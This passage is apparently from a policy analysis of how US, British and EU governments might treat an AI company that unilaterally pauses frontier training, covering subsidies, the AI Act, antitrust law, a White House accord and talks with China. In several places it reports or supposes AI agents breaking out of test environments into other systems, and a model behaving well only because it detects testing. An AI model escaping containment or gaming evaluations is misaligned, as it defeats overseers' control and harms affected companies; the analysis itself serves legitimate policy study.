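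Anthropic's private backers have also tied some of their support to growth, which the federal government mostly has not done. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. Google offers up to $20 billion, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets. Either offer is at least 75 times the maximum value of Anthropic's July 2025 defense award. A pause in training would not automatically make Anthropic miss these targets, but it could if the company also delayed new capacity or lost many customers. Investors could therefore put much more pressure on Anthropic to resume than the Pentagon could by cancelling a contract.

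Staff could also move to a rival without government help. Most noncompete agreements are unenforceable in California, so a researcher who wanted to keep training large models could leave within weeks. A few experienced people might help a rival more than a new federal contract would, especially if they knew which methods had worked on the model their old company had stopped training. They would have to keep that company's secrets, but it is hard to stop people from using general know-how.

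It is hard to predict how many researchers would leave. Those who joined the company because of its concern for safety might be more willing to stay if it paused, and a short pause with clear conditions for resuming would give the others less reason to leave. A rival might even find hiring harder for a while, because some AI researchers might hesitate to continue work that a leading company had just called too dangerous, much as some physicists declined to work on the hydrogen bomb.

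## Whether British and European governments would respond differently

A company that expected little support from Washington might hope for more from London or Brussels. Ministers there have less to lose from a pause, because most frontier developers are American and so is the lead at risk. They also have less to offer. They could endorse the company's warning, check its evidence, offer to host it or fund domestic competitors, but they have little say over the chips, power and contracts that its American rivals depend on.

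### British policy from Bletchley to 2026

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A week earlier the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced an AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced models. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that neither the summit nor the institute would produce a new international regulatory framework, though both could be first steps. The UK government recorded in the chair's statement after the summit that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

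Keir Starmer's government put more weight on growth. In January 2025 it accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Clifford recommended at least 20 times as much public computing power by 2030, and "AI growth zones" where data centers would get planning permission and electricity sooner. He also recommended continued support for the safety institute, so the plan added an industrial policy without replacing the safety policy.

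A month later Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the joint statement at the Paris summit. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Starmer also wanted good relations with Trump, which may have influenced the decision.

Three days after the summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and AI helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. The change looks much like the one at CAISI four months later, but the British institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI, and that summer it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.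 A developer that paused because it suspected its model of deceiving its trainers would find people there already working on the problem.

The institute cannot compel developers to hand over their models. An official told a UK Parliament committee that it complements Britain's regulators with a deeper understanding of models before release, but this depends on developers giving it access voluntarily. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic, which often warns about AI, had withheld its latest model from the institute. A less worried rival could do the same.

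Some British ministers also talked about a race. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, her first on AI as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) said "We are in a race for the future" and promised to "win for Britain". By April she was more worried about dependence. In *Britain must shape AI future*, Kaye reports her warning that five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 percent a year earlier. An official with this worry might not mind if one of the five slowed down.

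### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, his advisers told the Financial Times that they wanted to move away from a "US-centric model" of AI policy. UnHerd (2026) asked whom Britain was supposed to turn to instead, since the United States and China dominate the field.

In September, Burnham told the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker" in drawing up one set of global standards for frontier AI. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Britain was slow to act on its rhetoric. Wingate (*Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, 2026) reported that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control. Breese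 (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026) found that in October the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

Burnham went further on November 30, when he read to the House of Commons Liaison Committee from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. Its staff believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also thought that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

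Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
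- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four mentions slowing or stopping development. But a company that paused would give Burnham an example to use, and he seems willing to listen. Byrne (2026), the MP who questioned him, published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, in which the prime minister says that people at the leading labs had told him "intervention is needed".

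British law would change slowly. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated AI bill, and that the government has no timetable for one. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for comprehensive legislation, but ministers replied in November by stressing the role of existing regulators. The target for the compact is the G20 summit in November 2027. If a company had begun a six-month pause on the day Burnham spoke, it would have resumed training at the end of May, more than five months before the summit. Burnham acknowledged, however, that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner.

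Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain also needs both the United States and China on board with the compact. These are the two governments least likely to be swayed by a British endorsement.

### What the European Union funded, delayed and kept

The European Union also turned toward competitiveness, with more money and more law. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each, half as many as xAI had at one site in Memphis that year. In April the Commission made InvestAI part of its AI Continent Action Plan, which also covers data, skills and the use of AI by European industry.

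The Commission then loosened its main AI law. The AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems used in sensitive settings and for the general-purpose models they are built on. The digital omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify technology law, delayed the duties on "high-risk" systems. For uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028.

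These delays matter little for a safety pause because they do not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which cover the training of frontier models and which the Commission kept on schedule. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

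The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. At Anthropic's sales rate in the second quarter of 2026, the largest fine would be about $1.4 billion (0.03 × 4 × $11.6 billion), roughly what Anthropic was spending on computing every three weeks.

The first test of these powers may come from the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

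It is unclear whether the Commission could act against a model still in development, which matters for a pause. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents broke out during tests, so the exemption may cover those incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers contest this. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could keep a rival's finished model out of Europe but could do little about one the rival was still training.

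### The offers to Anthropic

After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, several European politicians tried to attract the company. Matthias Mieves, the digital policy spokesman of Germany's Social Democrats, wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and von der Leyen in March 2026. He suggested a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich, money from European investors such as pension funds, and a guarantee that governments would work with Anthropic. Mieves admitted to Deutsche Welle that the chance of success was low. Daniel Abbou, who heads a German AI industry association, doubted that Anthropic could leave the United States, because it depends on American investors and cloud companies. He thought a joint research lab in Europe would be more realistic.

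London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, invited Anthropic to his city and praised its "steadfastness" under pressure, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. The national government was more discreet. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that officials drew up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock market listing, with the support of the prime minister's office. Anthropic announced a bigger London site in April. The British campaign may have helped, but City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* also describes strong demand from British businesses, which would have been enough reason to expand without the campaign.

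A further offer came after the American export restriction in June, when Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, asked the European Commission to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He did not say whether he meant a subsidiary, a shareholding or something else, and the Commission had not replied publicly by June 29, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026).

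The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called the idea unrealistic, partly because Trump might retaliate and partly because it considered Anthropic deeply patriotic. It also quoted Pröll's appeal for a company that "prioritizes safety over speed", which is the closest any of these politicians came to welcoming a slower developer. Most of the offers were made for other reasons. The British proposals were about investment, and Pröll wanted to make sure Europeans would not lose access to the best models again. A company that had stopped building new models would be less useful for either purpose.

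A European office would also give a paused company little protection from Washington. Under another order like Lutnick's in June, many staff at a London or Munich lab would lose access to the systems they were supposed to study. To escape American authority, the company would have to move its ownership, chips and models abroad, and American officials could use export controls to block the transfer of the chips and models.

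### What each could do about a pause

| Response | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse the warning | Likely if the AI Security Institute agreed | Possible, but slower |
| Check the evidence | Strong technical staff, voluntary access | Legal powers, contested before release |
| Offer a home | Has tried to expand Anthropic's London office | National politicians have asked, with no public answer from the Commission by late June |
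| Fund domestic rivals | Small sums so far | Larger sums, mostly not aimed at replacing one company |

The British institute's opinion would probably help a paused company most. It has tested frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI and worked with American testers to evaluate Kimi K3, so it could take its findings to people in Washington who know its work. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other countries. According to the Prime Minister's Office, his government's latest budget put another £500 million into a package that includes frontier AI testing and cyber defenses for schools, hospitals and councils.

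The company would have to cooperate fully. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its work. If a company paused but withheld its reasons from the institute, British ministers who supported the pause would be endorsing a claim they could not check, while the American president thinks such claims are exaggerated.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can make a developer's offer to take measures against a systemic risk legally binding, a power that no American agency has used on a frontier developer. A paused company could offer not to release its new model in Europe until it had met stated safety conditions. This would tie its hands in the sense described by CSET, because breaking the promise would cost it money as well as embarrass it. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office when it suspects that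 a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. If the paused company showed that its rivals' models had the same fault, the panel could use that to start an inquiry into them.

The company would, however, be admitting to a regulator that it had built something it considered dangerous, and the regulator might ask whether it had assessed the risk properly. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins themselves, and both may now face investigation.

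### Whether Europe would help those who continue

British and European officials want growth and more control over AI, but these aims give them less reason to favor the paused company's American rivals than fear of China gives Washington. After the June restriction, the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called for the "swift adoption" of measures to reduce dependence on American and Asian technology. If the European Parliament and member states approve them, the measures would favor European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). OpenAI and Google would then lose out along with Anthropic.

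European developers might gain, and some would probably argue that a pause was their chance to catch up. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told German radio in March that "we don't want our industry to be running on American AI". But the available money is small compared with American spending. At March 2026 exchange rates, the gigafactory fund is worth about $23 billion, which Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend in less than 12 days. Britain's planned state-backed AI research lab has £40 million, which the four companies spend in about 38 minutes.

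Suppose the best European developer would reach the dangerous capability in month 24, nine months after the closest American rival in the earlier example. The European developer would shorten the benefit of the pause only if it got there before month 15, which means working more than 24 / 15 = 1.6 times as fast from the first day. European subsidies are therefore very unlikely to cancel the benefit of an American company's pause, even if governments gave all of them to one developer.

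British ministers have a stronger reason to stay friendly with the American companies that do not pause. City AM reports that OpenAI has promised to make London its largest research hub outside the United States, and Google DeepMind is already based there. A minister who wanted those jobs might praise the paused company's caution without criticizing its competitors. That response would be milder than the one pessimists fear from Washington, but it would not slow the competitors.

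### How much the response would matter

Europe could in principle lengthen the benefit of a pause by making it costly for rivals to continue. Suppose that the closest rival earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, that the Commission bars all its models from the first day, and that the rival cuts its computing power by the same fifth. Under the square-root assumption used earlier for chips, it would reach the dangerous capability in month

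15 / √0.8 ≈ 16.8

The six-month pause would then delay the capability by 4.8 months instead of 3.

Every assumption in that calculation favors the Commission. The rival's investors could cover the lost sales, and the Commission would need strong evidence to remove even one model. The Commission is also slow. OpenAI disclosed its break-in at Hugging Face in July, and the Commission may open a formal case in December or January. Opening the case would then have taken about as long as the whole pause in the example. If the Commission moved faster, Trump might treat the ban as an attack on American companies and give the rival more help.

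Europe has more leverage over the industry through the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But withholding those machines would mainly affect chips made years later, and the Dutch government has so far restricted sales to China, not to the factories that supply American developers.

The British response would matter more if the company that paused were Google DeepMind. Many of its researchers work in London, and Hassabis, its chair, spoke to Burnham about the risks two days before the November speech. Ministers could see more of the evidence directly, and British jobs would be at stake. Even then, DeepMind's American parent would decide whether to resume, and most of the chips would be in the United States.

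## Whether presentation and coordination could change the response

A company that paused would still have to deal mainly with Washington, but it could choose when officials heard about the pause, what reasons it gave and whether it asked competitors to stop too. Anthropic faced some of these choices in November 2026. On November 30, Amodei revealed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from core development to safety, alignment and monitoring, according to a Chinese news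 report, *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026).

The delay is one of the closest things yet to a unilateral safety pause. It is too recent to show how the government will treat the company, but it provides a real announcement to compare with the alternatives.

### Whom to tell first, and what to call the danger

A company could brief security agencies a few days before it announced a pause to the public. Officials who had already seen the evidence could vouch for it when the news broke, and would rely less on what the company's competitors told them.

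Officials might also act on what they heard. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes how senior officials spent about a day in June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took part in tense calls with Amodei, and the export controls followed. Anthropic had assured officials that the model was safe, but they learned of the flaw from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. A company that announced a pause would be disclosing the bad news itself, so officials would have less reason to feel misled. But it should probably decide before first calling officials which of its existing models, if any, it would be willing to withdraw.

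Describing the danger as a national security threat would fit the administration's existing worries. Officials took Mythos seriously as a hacking tool in April, while Trump called the broader warnings of September a hoax. The wording may not explain the difference, though, since in April Anthropic had a finished model and a list of software flaws it had found, while in September the companies were asking for a slower industry.

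Officials who come to see a model as a weapon are likely to want control over it. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). If the model is a weapon, China may be building one too, which is the usual argument for going faster.

The security label would also mislead officials if the company's real worry was that it could not control the model. But sometimes both descriptions are true. A model that escapes from a test and breaks into other companies' systems is both a security threat and evidence that its developer has lost control of it.

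### What stops, and for how long

Anthropic lost its Pentagon work over what the military could do with Claude, so a paused company would do well to promise that government users could keep the models they already had. It would then have to define the pause carefully, because a halt to all training would rule out repairs like the new filter Anthropic trained to get Fable 5 back on the market. The company would need an exception for safety fixes, and outsiders would need a way to check that it wasn't using the exception to make the model more capable.

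Critics could say that a company still selling its products can't be very frightened. The company could reply that the danger lies in the next model, but this is convincing only if it can explain how that model differs.

An end date would give officials a reason to wait. Most ways to help a rival are too slow to matter in six weeks. SpaceX has to give Anthropic 90 days' notice before taking back its chips, and the Pentagon needed 220 days to replace Claude. In the earlier example, where the closest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay would hold back the dangerous capability by the full six weeks. If the rival were only one month behind, the last two weeks would not hold it back any further. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart".

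A company that sets an end date for its pause can reach that date with the problem unsolved. It would then have to resume anyway or ask for more time, and officials who had tolerated a six-week pause might not accept twelve weeks. The pause that flu researchers began in 2012 was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year. If the company instead gave only conditions for resuming and no date, opponents could describe the pause as permanent.

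A date for a public review and a test the model must pass would avoid some of this. Amodei's "at least six weeks" leaves room for an extension, but the passage announcing the delay gives no measure of when security and alignment will be good enough.

### Evidence that officials can test

Test results matter because officials can check them without trusting the company's motives. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring tests of powerful models by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A company that paused could arrange such tests without waiting for a law and give officials the results.

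Government testers might not be free to say what they found. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which had raised concerns about their independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). If the White House had already dismissed the company's warning, these testers might hesitate to confirm it. The company could also give the evidence to Britain's AI Security Institute and to private evaluators, though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

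Good evidence can also backfire, because an intelligence agency might want the company to finish a model that has proved so good at hacking.

### Two announcements of the same pause

Suppose a company stops training because its unfinished model keeps escaping from tests. It could publish an appeal:

> Our next model could be catastrophic for humanity, and we have stopped training it. No company can build this technology safely under today's competitive pressure. We call on every other developer to stop as well, and on Congress to make them. We will resume when we are confident it is safe.

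Or it could publish a notice:

> On March 1 we paused training of our next model for 90 days. In tests, an unfinished version twice broke out of its test environment and reached the internet. The NSA and CAISI have the records and can repeat the tests. Our current models did not break out in the same tests, and all our customers, including the armed forces, will keep access to them. We will resume training if the new model does not break out in 300 attempts. If it has not passed by May 30, we will publish the results and explain what we will do next.

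The appeal would probably do badly in Washington. In it, the company asks Congress to restrict competitors, which Vance and Sacks taught officials to distrust, and offers those officials nothing to examine. The notice reads more like a product recall. It fits Sacks's view that a company should deal with its own unsafe product, and it does not give the Pentagon an immediate reason to look for another supplier.

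Officials can check what the number of attempts in the notice implies. If a model escaped in 1 percent of attempts, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no escapes in 300 attempts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test would be much less informative if the model could tell it was being tested and behaved well because of that.

The notice has a serious drawback if the whole industry is at risk. It describes a fault in one company's model, so officials might tolerate the pause and see no reason to examine other companies' models. The appeal is more honest about a danger that rivals share, but it is more likely to annoy the officials who could do something about those rivals.

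Amodei has a similar problem with his audience. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) is frustrated that Amodei opens his essays with AI's great potential and asserts with little argument that things will go well if everyone does their job. These openings may reassure officials who dislike "doomers", but they weaken the warning for readers who are already worried.

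Anthropic's announcement had features of both versions. Like the notice, it gave dates and a purpose, but Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, so officials had no particular failure to examine. He also made the announcement in an essay proposing new laws for the whole industry, including one that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next.

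It would be hard to find out whether such wording changes officials' minds. A researcher could show each announcement to a random half of a group and ask whether the government should help the company's rivals. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 40 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researcher would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 390

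people for each version. That is easy with members of the public, but there may not be 780 officials whose opinion of a pause would matter. An experiment on voters would show how much political cover each wording gives, which is useful but is not the same thing.

### The case for stopping together

A company's rivals can keep training however well it words its announcement, so most people in the industry who want a slowdown want a joint one.

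Anthropic made this case on June 4, 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, which Axios describes as the first explicit call by a frontier developer for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic's main concern in the report is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with less and less human involvement. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic thought a lone pause would achieve little, so it wanted leading labs in several countries to be able to slow down or stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had done so.

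The analysis from Fudan, a Chinese university, is skeptical. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public three days before it published the report, and it released Fable 5 five days after publication. Marcus called the report a "bait and switch", because faster programming under human supervision is very different from AI that builds itself. Holger Mueller, an industry analyst, wondered whether Anthropic wanted to stop its competitors from advancing. Calling for a joint pause shows much less commitment than starting one, because the company gives up nothing until everyone else agrees, though none of this makes the proposal wrong.

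Fudan also doubts the comparison with arms control. Anthropic had cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent for verification. Missiles change slowly, whereas developers can replace a frontier model within months, so the rules might be out of date by the time negotiators finished writing them.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 28 asked for less. It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

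Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it. Nolan suggests that the statement's careful, slightly vague language may reflect the political climate in Washington. The cautious wording probably helped collect signatures from competing companies, but the statement does not specify what would trigger a slowdown or commit any company to joining one.

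Amodei set a stricter condition in a post on X on December 6, saying the American industry should not pause unless China did too, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He also wanted any such pause to be verifiable, Betz reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). He called the chance of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", because a global pause could give researchers at least one or two more years to work on safety. He thought it more realistic that democracies would slow down while constraining China with export controls and better security, and that China would limit its own AI out of fear for the Communist Party's power.

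Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to reverse the order, with the United States pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and Amodei differ partly over how much time safety work needs. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead, so even a well-managed domestic slowdown would be too short.

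A national pause would also come closer than one company's pause to meeting Beijing's conditions for serious talks.

### Who would still be training

In the simple model used earlier, a pause of *p* months delays the dangerous capability by

min(*p*, *g*)

where *g* is the gap in months between the leader and the closest developer that does not stop. An agreement helps by removing the closest developers from that calculation.

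| Who stops | Closest developer still training | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | American rival, month 15 | 3 months |
| All American frontier developers | Chinese company, months 18 to 21 | 6 to 9 months |
| Every frontier developer in the world | None | As long as the pause lasts |

If all the American developers agreed to stop, officials would have no domestic rival at the frontier to support. They could still press the companies to break the agreement, and China would become the only obstacle to a longer pause. The agreement would also have to include every American developer. If it left out one that was four months behind the leader, the longest possible delay would drop to four months.

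Each company would have a reason to cheat. Suppose that one could gain *B* by secretly resuming training, that it would lose *P* if inspectors caught it, and that they would catch it with probability *q*. Cheating does not pay if

*q* > *B* / (*B* + *P*)

If the penalty is three times the gain, inspectors have to catch more than a quarter of cheats to deter cheating. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has begun working with could make this feasible in American companies. China would have to accept a similar arrangement, and the United States would have to accept Chinese inspectors.

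### The antitrust problem

American AI companies could break the law by agreeing with one another to pause. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement among competitors that simply limits output, without considering its benefits. For some other kinds of cooperation, such as setting technical standards, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Customers might see a joint pause as an output limit even if the companies considered it a safety standard.

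Good intentions would not necessarily protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. AI developers who said that competition was making their products unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

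On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, customers sued in the federal court for Northern California, alleging that AI companies had illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown, which would make the customers' subscriptions less valuable. Altman had said a pact might be close, but the plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case because several executives can publicly support the same idea without having made an agreement. Even so, a company's lawyers would notice that private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

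Ma reports that the plaintiffs had no objection to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objected to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. American law generally protects companies that jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would reduce competition, so "Pacing the Frontier" was much safer legally than a pact would have been.

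One company can slow down without anyone's permission, as Sacks said, but several companies acting together need something like it. Congress could give it by passing an exemption, which Senator Hawley has already called a "reward".

The president could also use a part of the Defense Production Act that lets him approve voluntary agreements among companies if the agreements help provide for the national defense. Companies that follow them get a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Trump would have to decide that slowing AI down helped to defend the country, and he has said the opposite.

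### The White House accord

Trump did bring the companies together on September 29, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists them as Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Huang and Musk. Huang's company sells chips to the others, so he had little reason to want fewer training runs.

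The accord asks companies that train frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
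- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

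None of the four layers limits how fast a company trains or requires it to stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The accord could still cause delays if an auditor found a problem that took time to fix. OpenAI was already pausing some work without the accord. On the day of the signing, Altman said that the company's approach to pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", and it had halted the rollout of a new model the day before.

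The accord may be more useful for a later joint pause than for slowing anyone down now. Outside auditors who already know a company's training systems could confirm that it had stopped, and the companies could use the regular meetings to discuss common rules. They would still need an antitrust exemption before discussing a joint pause, because a voluntary accord signed by the president does not change the Sherman Act.

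### What talks with China have produced

American and Chinese officials have agreed on a few narrow points. They held their first formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Amodei praised the channel as an incident-reporting hotline.

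If a company paused because its model had escaped from a test, American officials could use such a channel to warn Beijing to look for the same behavior in Chinese models. But a hotline does not limit what either country builds, and it cannot confirm that a data center has stopped training. Inspectors would need access to the chips or the companies to confirm that.

Trump also seemed reluctant to go further, despite the progress made during the visit. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his position a few days later. On the day he signed the accord, he said he saw no reason to do more with China "because we're leading", according to Rugaber and colleagues. By that reasoning, a smaller American lead would make him more interested in a deal. A joint American pause could shrink the lead, though he might press the companies to resume before he tried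 negotiating with Xi.
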